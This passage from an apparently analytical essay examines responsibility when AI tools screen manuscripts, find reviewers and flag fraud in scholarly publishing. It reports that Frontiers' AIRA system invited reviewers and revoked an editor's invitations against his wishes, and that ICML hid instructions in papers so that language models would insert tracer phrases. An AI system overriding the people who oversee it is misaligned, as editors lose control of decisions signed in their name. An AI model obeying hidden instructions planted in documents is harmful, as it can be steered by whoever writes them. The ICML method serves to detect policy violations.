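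### The editor as crumple zone

If the people with power stay out of sight, the blame can fall on someone with very little power. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

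One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, and neither pilot at the controls could feel through them what the other was doing. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes, though one mentioned further down that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors but had not yet replaced those on this aircraft.

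Under US aviation rules, the pilot in command is the "final authority" on the operation of an aircraft, and courts have upheld this even as computers have taken over more of the flying. Elish writes that control has been distributed but "responsibility has not scaled accordingly". Taylor & Francis' guide describes editors' authority in much the same terms.

Elish also noticed that regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. When the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. A vendor that sells a screening tool as purely advisory is protected in the same way. Because the tool only advises, it can never have wrongly rejected Daniel's paper, so the mistake has to be Ruth's.

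Editors usually have more time than those pilots did. The pilots had four minutes and twenty seconds between the sensors freezing and the crash, whereas Ruth could have put Daniel's manuscript aside until Friday. She is a crumple zone only to the extent that her workload or the software took that option away. She clearly is one in the version where the system rejects manuscripts in her name and she can't stop it. In the original version she is only partly one, because she also did not read the manuscript.

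Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents, and does not think every automated system produces them. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer instead of the technicians. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had spent months on the causes and assigned fault to the manufacturer.

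The risk to a journal therefore depends on the kind of mistake. If screening software passes a fraudulent article and readers ridicule it online, they may well look up the handling editor's name and blame that person. A wrongful rejection attracts no public attention. Daniel will probably put it down to bad luck and submit elsewhere, so nobody is held responsible, which is the outcome Nissenbaum feared. This is an inference from Elish's work on accidents in other industries, which did not cover journals.

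### Reviewers have closed minds too

Editors have always relied on judgements they could not inspect. A reviewer may recommend rejection because of a serious flaw or because the author is a rival, and the editor can't see the reviewer's reasoning to find out which. Matthias noted in a footnote that people invented examinations and psychological tests because they can't see one another's knowledge and intentions. If it is fair to hold Ruth responsible for a decision that rests on a reviewer's hidden reasoning, it is hard to see why a model's hidden reasoning should excuse her or give her a reason to avoid the model.

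This is a serious objection, and part of the usual answer to it is weak. Ruth can ask a reviewer to explain himself, but people often rationalise their decisions afterwards, so his explanation may not be the real reason. A language model will also explain its verdict on request, but the explanation may not reflect how it reached that verdict.

The reviewer, though, knows when he writes that if he defends a foolish objection, Ruth will think less of him and may stop inviting him. A model has no reputation of that kind to protect. The vendor has one, but mainly with the publisher that pays it.

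A model is easier to test than a human reviewer. Ruth could run it on 50 published studies whose quality hydrologists largely agree on. She could remove Daniel's name and run it again, or compare last year's version with this year's. No reviewer would put up with this, and a reviewer who reread a manuscript would be influenced by the first reading. Frangou, Volpe and Fiorillo (2025) write in their viewpoint *AI in scientific writing and publishing* that different tools often produce divergent results for the same manuscript, particularly after small changes in wording or formatting. If Daniel's score rose when he described his data as "1,400 measurements" instead of "six wells", Ruth would learn that wording alone can change the tool's score.

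Many editors would see only the tool's score. Without more access, they could not question the tool as they would a colleague or test it as an engineer would, so they would have good reason to say that the comparison with reviewers does not apply to them.

A reviewer who dislikes small samples harms the few authors whose work he reviews, while the same tendency in a widely used tool affects every author with a small sample, at every journal that uses it. But a consistent error leaves a pattern, and once somebody notices the pattern, the vendor can correct the error everywhere.

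The objection is mistaken because editors rely mostly on reviewers' reports, not on reviewers' minds. Suppose a reviewer writes that two of Daniel's wells draw on the same aquifer and so are not independent. Ruth and Daniel can check that without knowing the reviewer's motives, and they could check it equally well if a language model had written it. But an eminent professor who writes only "not of sufficient interest" gives them no more to work with than a score of 2 out of 10 would.

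Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, applies a similar test to reviewers who use AI. A model-generated criticism can be acceptable if the reviewer has assessed it independently, agrees with it and can defend it from their own understanding of the paper. Ye worries about "unowned judgment", which enters consequential work with nobody prepared to answer for it. By this standard, Ruth could have relied on a machine's criticism of Daniel's methods if she had checked it, agreed with it and could defend it herself, but she had only a number, which gave her nothing to check.

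### Whether accuracy can replace an explanation

One argument for trusting the number anyway is that accuracy matters more than explainability, and that medical models should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. *The Allure of Simplicity* attributes this position to the philosopher Alex John London (2019), among others. London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They did have a theory for radical mastectomy, that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop the cancer coming back, but clinical trials eventually showed that it was false. London concluded that careful testing protects patients better than a plausible explanation does.

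He attached strict conditions to this. Developers should validate a tool for a specific task, on varied real-world data and against current practice. Clinicians should use it only for that task, and someone should keep checking it once it is in use.

A program that looks for duplicated images could meet these conditions, because experts can usually establish whether two images match and then count the program's mistakes. It is harder to say what the correct score for a paper's methods would be, and harder still for its novelty or significance. The developer of a scoring tool would probably have to measure its accuracy by how well its scores agree with the past decisions of editors and reviewers.

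One of London's own examples is a program that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It ranked patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. The ranking accurately predicted outcomes under standard care, but using it to decide who needed intensive care would have been dangerous. In the same way, a model trained on journals' past decisions might learn that studies with hundreds of wells tend to get published, and it could predict publication correctly while misjudging Daniel's methods.

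Suppose, however, that the tool passes every test and wrongly marks down only 5% of sound manuscripts. If the journal receives 2,000 sound manuscripts a year, 100 authors are in Daniel's position. Ruth can truthfully tell each of them that the tool is right about 95% of sound manuscripts, but that does not answer a question about one manuscript. Matthias made this point about lifts, writing that a statistic about their performance is no guarantee against errors and so does not usefully answer the question of responsibility. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the engineers of a tumour detector that is 94% accurate could excuse every missed tumour by saying that the model was performing as expected.

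London could reply that an editor skimming 40 manuscripts might wrongly reject 200 sound ones a year, even while explaining every rejection. He called a blanket preference for simpler models in medicine "a lethal prejudice", and an author might well prefer the process that makes fewer mistakes. But a drug can cure a patient even if no one can explain how it works, while an author who receives an unexplained rejection doesn't know what to fix or whether to appeal. Frangou and colleagues argue that authors need to understand the basis of an assessment so that they can contest it.

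Proven accuracy could justify Ruth in using the scores to decide which manuscripts to read first, but it gives her nothing to put in the letter to Daniel. A partial explanation might have been enough, or at least a note that the number of sampling sites had lowered Daniel's score would have sent her to the relevant page. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations produced after a model's output can help clinicians justify their decisions. Hong Zhou, who formerly directed AI products at the publisher Wiley, similarly writes in The Scholarly Kitchen (2025) that editors need to know why a tool recommends something as well as what it recommends.

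### Owing an answer without deserving blame

So far, "responsible" has mostly meant "open to blame", but Matthias began his essay by distinguishing two meanings. Calling someone responsible can mean that she ought to be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or that other people may rightly resent, censure or praise her. Ruth's lack of control is a good reason not to resent her, but a poor reason for her to leave Daniel's email unanswered.

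In everyday life, people accept that someone can be accountable for a mistake without being to blame for it. A restaurant owner who serves a bad oyster from a reputable supplier apologises and refunds the meal, but no sensible customer thinks she acted immorally. Cooper and colleagues similarly argue that people can be accountable for a harm they did not directly cause, for instance because of their position in an organisation or because they can explain what happened. For Ye, accountability also covers who must explain an error and revise the decision.

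In the original story, Ruth deserves some blame for criticising methods she had not read, but none for the fault in the tool, which she had no practical way to discover. Her obligations to Daniel go well beyond her share of the blame. She should tell him that a machine's score influenced the decision, admit that she can't find the weakness she reported, and reconsider the manuscript. She should also tell the publisher, because other authors may have had the same experience.

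If the system rejects manuscripts automatically, the editor isn't to blame for the rejection itself. She still owes Daniel a reply because the letter carried her name, and she can at least tell him what happened and who can reverse it. She also controls whether her name stays on such letters. If she leaves it there for another year after the publisher has ignored two complaints, she becomes harder to excuse.

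Separating explanation from blame could make it too easy for a journal to send every author a gracious explanation, accept that nobody was at fault and change nothing. Bovens's requirement that consequences be possible guards against this. In Daniel's case, the most useful consequence would be for the publisher to withdraw the tool until the vendor fixes it.

An editor also can't be held responsible for what she has no power to do. Ruth can't explain criteria that the vendor refuses to disclose, or reopen a manuscript that the system has locked. Demanding this of her would again blame her for something she doesn't control, this time for missing explanations instead of mistakes. Those duties fall to the publisher, which chose the tool and could have tested it. Ruth can write to Daniel, but only the publisher can search its records for the other authors whose small samples counted against them.

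## Software that chooses and invites reviewers

In June 2026, an editor resigned because he could not stop software from inviting reviewers for a manuscript he was handling. COPE accepts automation of this step because it comes before the final decision. An editor loses more control when the tool also sends and withdraws invitations than when it only suggests names.

### How a tool finds a reviewer

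A reviewer-finding tool compares a description of the manuscript with descriptions of possible reviewers. The descriptions can be simple lists of keywords. In Leiden Madtrics' *Reflections on guest editing a Frontiers journal*, researchers who had edited a collection of articles explained that Frontiers' algorithm assigned keywords to each manuscript based on its content, then searched a database of reviewers for matches. Editors could adjust how much each keyword counted.

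Other tools compare meanings instead of individual words. A program like SPECTER2 could match a manuscript about heart attacks with a cardiologist who always writes "myocardial infarction".

Both methods find people who write about similar topics, which is only part of what makes a good reviewer. A keyword such as "network" could match a study of neurons with a specialist in computer networks. Some tools also depend on what reviewers enter about themselves. Kamila Markram, a co-founder of Frontiers, said in Research Information's *Algorithms help assign reviewers more quickly* that "the algorithm is only as good as the keywords that people put in".

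Software can search far more researchers than even a well-connected editor knows. According to Springer Nature's page *Finding reviewers*, its Reviewer Finder has access to more than six million researcher profiles and five years of reviewing records from older systems.

Reviewing records help an editor, or a ranking program, choose among the candidates. JBJS's *Inviting Reviewers*, a help page for editors in orthopaedics, lists what the system shows about each person, including subject classifications that match the manuscript, reviews in progress, invitations declined, average time taken and average rating from editors. Most of these figures measure whether someone replies and delivers on time, and only the rating reflects the quality of their reports.

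Tools also look for conflicts of interest, for example when a reviewer and an author work together. Springer Nature's tool does this automatically and shows the editor what it finds. In March, Wiley added to its submission system a conflict check based on matching reviewers' names (Research Exchange, *Release notes*, 2026). Such checks can find only what somebody has recorded, so they would probably miss an old personal dispute that an editor may know about.

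As long as the tool only produces a list, the editor can ignore it, reorder it or add names. She may also be able to see the reasons for a recommendation. Frontiers' *Associate Editor Guidelines* (2021) told editors to click on "Details" to see why the software had recommended someone. A short explanation helps because an editor who sees that the match rests on the word "network" can discard it in seconds.

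### When the software sends the invitations

Elsevier offers a form of automatic invitation in which the editor still chooses every reviewer. As the publisher explains in *Found the right reviewers?*, an editor can name alternates, whom the system invites only if someone declines or an invitation expires. The editor then does not have to return to the manuscript after every refusal. In an experiment, Elsevier encouraged its in-house scientific editors to use the feature more, and manuscripts spent less time waiting for an editor to act.

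Invitations can also end automatically. Elsevier's system can withdraw an invitation that goes unanswered for a set period, and Scholastica's *Reviewer reminders and reviewer deadlines* describes a similar option that each journal can turn on. Springer Nature lets editors invite more reviewers than they need. Once enough have accepted, the publisher tells anyone else who tries to accept that the journal no longer needs them.

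Withdrawing surplus invitations is reasonable because it spares reviewers from writing reports that the editor won't use, but it gives the places to whoever accepts first. If reviewers accept 22% of invitations, as they did in 2024, ten invitations will produce about two acceptances, which is enough for most articles at Frontiers. A leading expert who opens the email on Thursday may lose her place to someone who accepted on Tuesday. This does little harm if the editor chose all ten people, but more if a program chose some of them.

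At Frontiers, a program chooses some of the reviewers. In its early years, the publisher told everyone on a journal's large board about every submission and let them volunteer. According to Markram, this cut the time needed to find a reviewer from as much as two months to a few minutes. As the journals grew, board members complained about the number of emails, and Frontiers developed an algorithm that invited ten people, then ten more if none of them was interested.

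By February 2026, Frontiers' *Review guidelines for editors* described automatic invitations to reviewers that go out in batches after the fifth day of peer review. The editor can see who is due to receive one and remove names. An editor who invites three reviewers within three days gets another three days before the next batch. Editors who need more than five days to assess the manuscript must ask for an extension. Otherwise, the software can start inviting reviewers before the editor has decided whether the manuscript should be reviewed.

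This weaker kind of human in the loop relies on the editor being available to step in, but Frontiers' associate editors are unpaid and have other jobs. The guest editors who wrote for Leiden Madtrics complained in 2022 that they had three days to invite enough reviewers, and that the deadline kept running through weekends, holidays and their summer break. They said that some people they considered unqualified ended up reviewing papers, and that retracting invitations took a lot of emailing. Even Frontiers staff could not always change key settings.

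Frontiers apologised for the experience described in the blog in its *Response to the Leiden Madtrics blog* (2022). It explained that its algorithms, including those that identify reviewers, were generally less well trained in the social sciences, and said it had since addressed many of the criticisms. An editor in the social sciences would want to know about this limitation before agreeing to handle a manuscript.

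### The dispute at *Frontiers in Systems Neuroscience*

Michael Okun, a neuroscientist at the University of Nottingham, was an associate editor of *Frontiers in Systems Neuroscience*. According to his account, which Singh Chawla reported for The Transmitter, the journal asked him in early May 2026 to be the handling editor for a manuscript on the dynamics of neuronal networks. He invited about half a dozen reviewers, but before any had accepted, AIRA, the publisher's AI system, began inviting others. Two of AIRA's candidates accepted, and Okun says neither had relevant expertise.

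He reported this to Frontiers, which told him to ignore AIRA's requests and keep finding reviewers himself. He did so, and one of his experts accepted. AIRA then revoked all his other invitations, in at least one case only hours after he had sent it.

Frontiers has not publicly explained why AIRA did this. The most likely reason is the ordinary rule about surplus invitations. The manuscript probably needed two reviewers. If AIRA counted the two reviewers it had recruited, Okun's expert was the third, and everyone still considering an invitation was surplus. If so, telling Okun to ignore AIRA's reviewers was useless, because the software still counted them.

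Okun stayed when Frontiers began automating the editorial process because he reasoned that editors could still ensure good peer review as long as they could turn the automation off. He later asked the editorial office, by email and in a meeting, to turn the AI assistant off. According to his resignation statement, quoted in NeuroDojo's *Frontiers bypasses editors for algorithms* (2026), the office told him this was impossible and made vague promises of future improvements. He announced his resignation on 10 June.

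Shuzo Sakata, a professor at the University of Strathclyde who also edited for the journal, told Singh Chawla about a similar experience. After he decided to reject a manuscript, the system invited another reviewer without his permission. Associate editors at Frontiers recommend rejection to a chief editor, who confirms it, so the software may have treated the manuscript as still under review. Sakata no longer accepts manuscripts from the journal.

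Singh Chawla contacted dozens of the journal's editors. Several replied that they had not had Okun's problems with AIRA, though some of them had handled few papers. Two other neuroscientists complained of poor matching. One of them, Mathew Diamond, said that 97% of the frequent requests he received from Frontiers to act as an editor were for manuscripts outside his expertise. These complaints suggest that Okun's case was not isolated, especially as the guest editors had made much the same complaint about a different Frontiers journal four years earlier, but they do not show how often AIRA overrides an editor.

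### Frontiers' reply

Frederick Fenter, Frontiers' chief executive editor, said that the publisher regretted Okun's bad experience and that its offer to discuss his concerns remained open. He said Frontiers has used AI since 2018 to help editors find and invite reviewers, and that every feature is meant to save scientists time. According to Fenter, editors are entirely free to use or ignore the automated suggestions. They can review all recommendations before any invitation goes out, decide whom to invite and in what order, and add, remove or reassign reviewers at any point. They can also pause invitations at any stage, although nobody had made this clear in Okun's case. Fenter said a human editor makes every decision to accept or reject a paper.

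Fenter also reported that the average time Frontiers needs to find willing reviewers had fallen by 30% in a year. He said that 80% of handling editors found that automation helped with assigning reviewers and made it faster, and that 94% of authors rated their experience of peer review as good or excellent. He added that a research integrity team oversees the automated quality checks, and that Frontiers remains committed to keeping human expertise at the centre of peer review.

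Okun and Fenter may both be right about the off switch. The editorial office could have meant that it could not remove AIRA from the journal, while Fenter meant that an editor can pause the invitations for one manuscript. But Okun had reported the problem, written emails and attended a meeting, and apparently did not learn about the pause. The instructions on inviting reviewers in the *Review guidelines for editors* did not include it either. They covered only how to remove names and gain three days. An editor can't use a control he doesn't know about, and Okun can hardly be blamed for not knowing, since he had asked.

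Fenter's account of editors' discretion also leaves out the event that made Okun resign. Editors gain little from being able to add and remove reviewers if the software can cancel the invitations they send.

The 30% figure reflects a benefit to authors, who often wait weeks for a journal to find a reviewer, but it measures how soon people agree to review, not whether they are suitable. The two reviewers whom Okun considered unqualified would have improved the average. Authors' ratings have a similar weakness, because an author may give a high rating to a reviewer who missed the paper's main flaw. The 80% figure is the most relevant to editors' control, but an average across all of Frontiers' journals could hide serious problems in fields where the matching works badly.

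Frontiers began an internal review to find out where communication had broken down and to prevent similar cases. Its stated purpose did not include examining whether software should invite reviewers without an editor's approval. Frontiers does not appear to have published the result. In August, the page for *Frontiers in Systems Neuroscience* still described a platform that invites reviewers automatically if none have been assigned after a certain time.

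That month, Frontiers also summed up its policy on its *Technology and platforms* page as "AI flags, humans decide", and gave manuscript screening, scope classification and fraud detection as examples of how it uses AI. The slogan fits those uses better than reviewer invitations, because a warning about a doctored image has no effect until someone acts on it, whereas an invitation has already gone out to the reviewer.

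### The journal that DOAJ refused

In 2025 the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), an index that vets journals before listing them, rejected a journal for using a proprietary "black-box" AI to pick reviewers with no human oversight. DOAJ regarded this as an ethical red flag. *Peer-review using AI* (Smith, 2025) summarises the case from "Help or hindrance", a post that DOAJ published on 16 September.

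DOAJ did not oppose using AI for this purpose. In Smith's summary, it accepted evidence that AI can widen the pool of reviewers, but warned that the tools make mistakes, especially outside science and engineering, and can invent reviewers. It therefore wanted people to validate the selections. It also advised editors to send fewer and better-matched invitations, because mass invitations wear reviewers out. This is a problem for any system that invites many people because it expects most to refuse. If researchers receive so many irrelevant requests that they ignore them all, the system has to send even more.

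*Frontiers in Systems Neuroscience* is itself in DOAJ's index. Frontiers publishes a general description of how it matches and invites reviewers, and gives its editors ways to intervene, while the rejected journal apparently had no human check at all. Okun's experience suggests that the difference can be smaller in practice. An index that assesses a journal's written policies would have difficulty detecting this, since under those policies editors are in control.

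Smith reports that DOAJ was updating its application guide to require clear AI policies, but the guide may only recommend them. *Retningslinjer for kunstig intelligens og automatiserte verktøy*, Norsk nettverk for diamantpublisering's Norwegian translation of the guide's AI section, presents the section as best practice and says that journals should publish rules on how authors, reviewers and editors may use automated tools.

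Still, DOAJ could affect a whole journal by refusing to list it, whereas Okun's resignation removed only one of a very large number of editors at Frontiers. A refusal also puts the consequence on the organisation that chose the software instead of on the person named beside the article.

### Whose advice the decision rests on

Okun's account does not contradict Fenter's statement that humans make every decision to accept or reject. If Okun had stayed and AIRA's two reviewers had both endorsed the manuscript, the decision would still formally have been his. For most types of article at Frontiers, two endorsements are enough for the editor to consider acceptance. The guest editors said that Frontiers encouraged them to accept at that point, however many other reviewers had recommended rejection. But Okun could have refused, invited more reviewers or dismissed the two he had.

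But to use that power well, he would have had to see what was wrong with the reports. An editor can often spot a bad objection by checking it against the manuscript, but it is much harder to notice an objection that the reviewer didn't know enough to raise. Editors consult specialists because they can't check everything themselves, and they guard against missing objections mainly by choosing the right specialists. Okun might know that one colleague always checks the statistics and that another has spent years on the same type of recording. If software picks other people, he still signs the decision letter but has lost his best means of making a good decision.

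Editors may keep inviting the same friends or pick reviewers who will give the answer they want, and they have never controlled who accepts their invitations. These are good reasons to have software suggest unfamiliar names, and perhaps for a journal to require at least one reviewer from outside the editor's circle. But they don't justify cancelling invitations that an editor has sent to experts.

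The loss of control matters more because the editor's name appears on the published article and, under Frontiers' *Review guidelines for editors*, anyone who accepts a manuscript is "publicly certifying the publication as a valid scholarly contribution". Okun would be in the moral crumple zone if the article turned out to be badly flawed, because readers would see his name and the reviewers' names, but not that a program had recruited two of the reviewers against his wishes. He said he had no intention of attaching his name to such a process.

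He told Singh Chawla that he favours using language models to find experts as long as the human editor is consulted, a condition close to the "active oversight" of reviewer selection that Kaebnick and colleagues recommended. He said he could even accept a fully automated journal if it was open about being automated.

A publisher could meet that condition without losing much speed. The software could still find candidates and prepare invitations, but send them only after the editor had approved the names. It could count only approved reviewers towards the number required, so that an unsuitable volunteer could not displace an expert. It could also leave the editor's own invitations in place unless she withdrew them. The drawback is that no new invitations would go out while an editor was ill or on holiday, and the author would have to wait. The journal could then pass the manuscript to another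 editor, who would at least know whom to ask.

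## Automated screening and desk rejection

An editor can replace a poor reviewer, but a manuscript that fails an integrity check may never reach a reviewer. Mistakes at this stage can also do more harm, since a false suspicion of fraud can damage an author's career, while a low score for fit only takes up some of their time.

### What the tools give an editor to check

Text-overlap checkers such as iThenticate compare a manuscript with millions of documents, which COPE points out no human could do. They return the matching passages and the percentage of text that matches. The percentage alone means little, because authors describe standard laboratory methods in nearly identical words. But an editor can read the passages and see within minutes whether the author copied someone's argument or merely described how to prepare a sample.

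Image checkers search a manuscript's figures for regions that match each other or match figures in other articles. They typically show the matching regions side by side. An editor may need a specialist to judge whether a match is innocent, for instance because two experiments shared a control, but both can look at the same evidence.

Some paper-mill detectors search for signs that an editor can verify, such as "tortured phrases", which are awkward rewordings of scientific terms. Others measure a general resemblance to known fakes. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that reads only titles and abstracts. The team took 2,202 cancer papers that journals had retracted as paper-mill products and an equal number of presumably genuine ones, and trained a language model on most of them.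 The model scores each sentence and averages the scores. It was 91% accurate and flagged 9.87% of 2.6 million cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024.

A publisher could show editors which sentences raised a paper's score, but a sentence that resembles paper-mill writing is not evidence that anyone invented the data. Scancar and colleagues call flagging "a statistical screen, not an attribution of misconduct".

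The model's developers also had to guess which papers were genuine. They took many of their examples of genuine papers from leading journals and from Nordic countries with no recorded paper-mill retractions, which created a risk that the model would learn to penalise the English of Chinese authors. To reduce this risk, they included 101 papers from Chinese institutions and 600 highly cited ones from Taiwan. The finished model flagged 36% of cancer papers from Chinese institutions. Many of those papers may have come from paper mills, but an editor who saw only the flag could not tell whether a paper came from a mill or from an honest author whose prose resembled a mill's template.

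AI-text detectors estimate whether a language model produced the text. This is different from detecting fraud, since many journals let authors use AI for writing if they disclose it. Zhou and Soulière, who worked at Wiley and Frontiers when they reported on COPE's 2025 forum, describe three types of detector. The first searches for telltale phrases, such as a chatbot's remark about its knowledge cutoff, which an editor can see and an author can easily delete. The second measures how predictable the wording is. The third, which Zhou and Soulière call an opaque "black box", is a classifier trained on examples of human and AI writing.

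### How often AI-text detectors are wrong

The opaque classifiers are also the most accurate. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on 50,156 peer reviews. Humans wrote some of the reviews in 2017 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed, and language models wrote others or polished the human ones. Pangram, a commercial classifier, identified 98.3% of the fully AI-written reviews and flagged none of the purely human ones. Its competitor GPTZero identified 95.8% and wrongly flagged 1% of the human reviews. The best open-source detector, which relies on the text's predictability, identified only 70%.

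All five detectors did worse on human reviews that a model had only polished for grammar, flow and clarity. Pangram classified 3.1% of these as AI-written, and GPTZero 3.4%, although both could have labelled them "mixed". Saha and colleagues calculate that an error rate of 3% would produce 2,250 wrongful accusations at a conference with 75,000 reviews. That assumes every reviewer had used AI only for polishing, so the real number would be lower. But the commercial detectors may have trained on some of the human reviews in the test, which would make their results look too good.

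*SnapJudge* (2026) presents a newer detector with the same weakness. Its developers set the threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.005% on their calibration texts, yet the detector frequently labelled polished reviews as AI. A vendor's error rate is therefore of little use to a journal unless the vendor tested the tool on the kind of writing the journal receives. Researchers who write in a second language have the most reason to polish their text with AI, and according to Zhou and Soulière, many already worry that detectors will penalise them for it.

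### Why many flagged authors are honest

Even a tool with low error rates can be wrong about a large share of the manuscripts it flags, because honest manuscripts usually far outnumber fraudulent ones. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 submissions, of which 50 are fraudulent. Its tool catches 90% of the fraudulent manuscripts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 45 fraudulent manuscripts and 19 honest ones, so about 30% of the flagged manuscripts are honest.

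If only 10 of the 1,000 submissions are fraudulent, the same tool catches 9 of them and wrongly flags about 20 honest ones. About 69% of the flagged manuscripts are then honest, even though the tool is just as accurate.

If a fraction *p* of submissions is fraudulent, and the tool flags a fraction *c* of the fraudulent manuscripts and a fraction *f* of the honest ones, then the fraction of flagged manuscripts that are honest is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *cp*].

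| Fraudulent manuscripts per 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Honest share of flagged manuscripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 20 | 69% |
| 20 | 18 | 20 | 52% |
| 50 | 45 | 19 | 30% |
| 460 | 414 | 11 | 3% |

An analysis of 53,000 submissions to six publishers found that the share of suspect submissions ranged from 2% to 46% depending on the journal, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). If a publisher installs one tool at all its journals, the same flag could be almost always right at one journal and wrong about half the time at another. The cancer model's 91% accuracy needs similar caution, because half the papers in its test set came from the paper-mill lists, while Scancar and colleagues cite an estimate of 3% for biology and medicine as a whole. They did, however, set their threshold to keep false positives down.

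Publishers share some screening through the Integrity Hub, which their trade association STM runs. STM (2025) reports that the hub screens 125,000 papers a month and intercepts about 1,000, or 0.8%, for "suspected paper mill activity". Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* (2026) gives a similar monthly figure for "submissions from paper mills", omitting "suspected". Neither figure shows how many of the intercepted papers had honest authors.

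The hub combines 15 tools that flag different patterns. If each tool independently flagged 2% of honest manuscripts, about 26% of honest manuscripts would receive at least one flag (1 − 0.98¹⁵). An editor could act only when two tools agreed, but might then miss a lot of fraud. Knowledgespeak reported that Frontiers compared several paper-mill detectors and found limited overlap between the manuscripts they flagged, partly because one relied more on information about authors and others on content or references.

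### Three ways to use a flag

If the journal with 64 flagged manuscripts, 19 of them genuine, rejects them all automatically, it breaks COPE's recommendation against leaving a rejection to a tool alone. It could tell an honest author who asks why only that the manuscript resembled known fakes and, if it were candid, that about 30% of such manuscripts are genuine. The author's advance consent might make the rejection more legitimate, but it would not give the author a reason for it.

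An editor who sees only a score can overrule it, but she has little basis for doing so. Reading the manuscript may not help much, because paper mills try to make their products look like ordinary research. If she follows the score every time, the same 19 honest authors are rejected, now under her name. She can tell an author the score and what the tool is supposed to detect, but the author still can't answer the charge because the editor can't say which sentence or figure caused it.

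The chairs of the position paper track at NeurIPS (2026), a large machine learning conference, came close to this second use. They had required authors to write their papers substantially themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. They then ran Pangram, which splits a paper into passages, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text and scores the paper by the percentage of passages it flags. The chairs rejected 77 papers solely because they scored at least 90%, and normally allowed no appeal. They rejected another 101 based on lower scores combined with other signs, such as an author's failure to declare AI use. For 123 more papers, they asked authors for evidence, such as a version history, that they had developed the content themselves.

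The chairs tested the detector before relying on it. It flagged fewer than half the passages in each of 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, before ChatGPT. The chairs also used passages of about 100 words instead of the usual 250 to 350, which cut the share of papers scoring 90% or more from 42.7% to 12.7%. That was a cautious choice, but it shows how much a paper's outcome can depend on a setting. In another test, no permitted type of editing triggered the detector, but the chairs had only ten text samples.

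Saha and colleagues discuss these rejections and do not think their own results contradict them. If a detector's errors were independent, a paper that AI had only polished would be unlikely to have even half its passages flagged. But errors may cluster, because one author's style could trigger the detector repeatedly. The three chairs put their names to the policy, and NeurIPS could tell such an author exactly which threshold the paper had crossed, but the chairs could offer only another probability for any particular passage.

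Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that the organisers of another machine learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), said they would not base decisions solely on AI detectors because of false positives. They asked anyone who suspected an AI-written review to look for further evidence, such as false claims. ICLR also rejects papers that make extensive, undisclosed use of AI, and it notes that such use often leads to invented references. Both the chair and the author can check whether a reference exists.

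An editor who sees the evidence can give a much better answer. If the tool shows her that two panels labelled as different patients are identical, she can tell the author so and ask for the original images. If the author replies that a colleague pasted in the wrong panel, she can check this against the originals. Zhou and Soulière recommend a similar approach to suspected undisclosed AI use, in which the editor asks a neutral question and rejects the manuscript only if the authors can't resolve the concern.

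The editor should check each warning before she writes to the authors. Babker (2026), in *AI-assisted peer review*, warns that automated checks often lead to requests for authors to reformat data or rerun analyses, sometimes because of a false positive or for no clear reason. If the editor forwards every warning unread, the 19 honest authors have to do the checking for her.

At 20 minutes per flag, the editor would need about 21 hours to check all 64. Checking all 1,000 submissions would take more than 330 hours. Matthias's objection that expert checking makes a machine pointless is therefore much weaker here than for methods scores, because she has to check only the small share of manuscripts that the tool flags. A publisher that fears helping paper mills can keep its general detection rules from authors and still show its editor the two panels.

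### The ICML desk rejections

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) desk-rejected 497 papers in 2026, about 2% of its submissions, because of how their authors behaved as reviewers. ICML requires qualified authors, whom it calls reciprocal reviewers, to review other people's papers.

ICML had two policies on AI use. The conservative policy banned language models at every stage of reviewing, apart from inadvertent use in tools such as spelling checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper's strengths and weaknesses or draft the review. Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and did so for 29.4% of main-track papers, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Reviewers also stated a preference. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal,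 Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' account, reports that nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to follow the conservative one.

To detect violations, the organisers hid instructions in the papers so that a human reader would not normally see them. If a reviewer gave the file to a language model, the model would usually include certain randomly chosen phrases in its text. The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false match among all the reviews under the conservative policy. They did not use general AI-text detectors.

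The organisers found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. A person checked every case to make sure the reviewer had not just noticed the hidden instructions and mentioned them. The organisers removed all 795 reviews and expelled the 51 reviewers who had the phrases in more than half of their reviews. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and the 497 rejected papers were theirs.

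The human check was narrow. Agarwal and colleagues state that they did not judge the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. The quality of the rejected papers did not matter either, since ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the conference to reject a negligent reviewer's own submissions "regardless of the merit". Within those limits, the organisers could answer a reviewer far better than with a detector score, because they could point to the phrases in the review and explain how those phrases got there.

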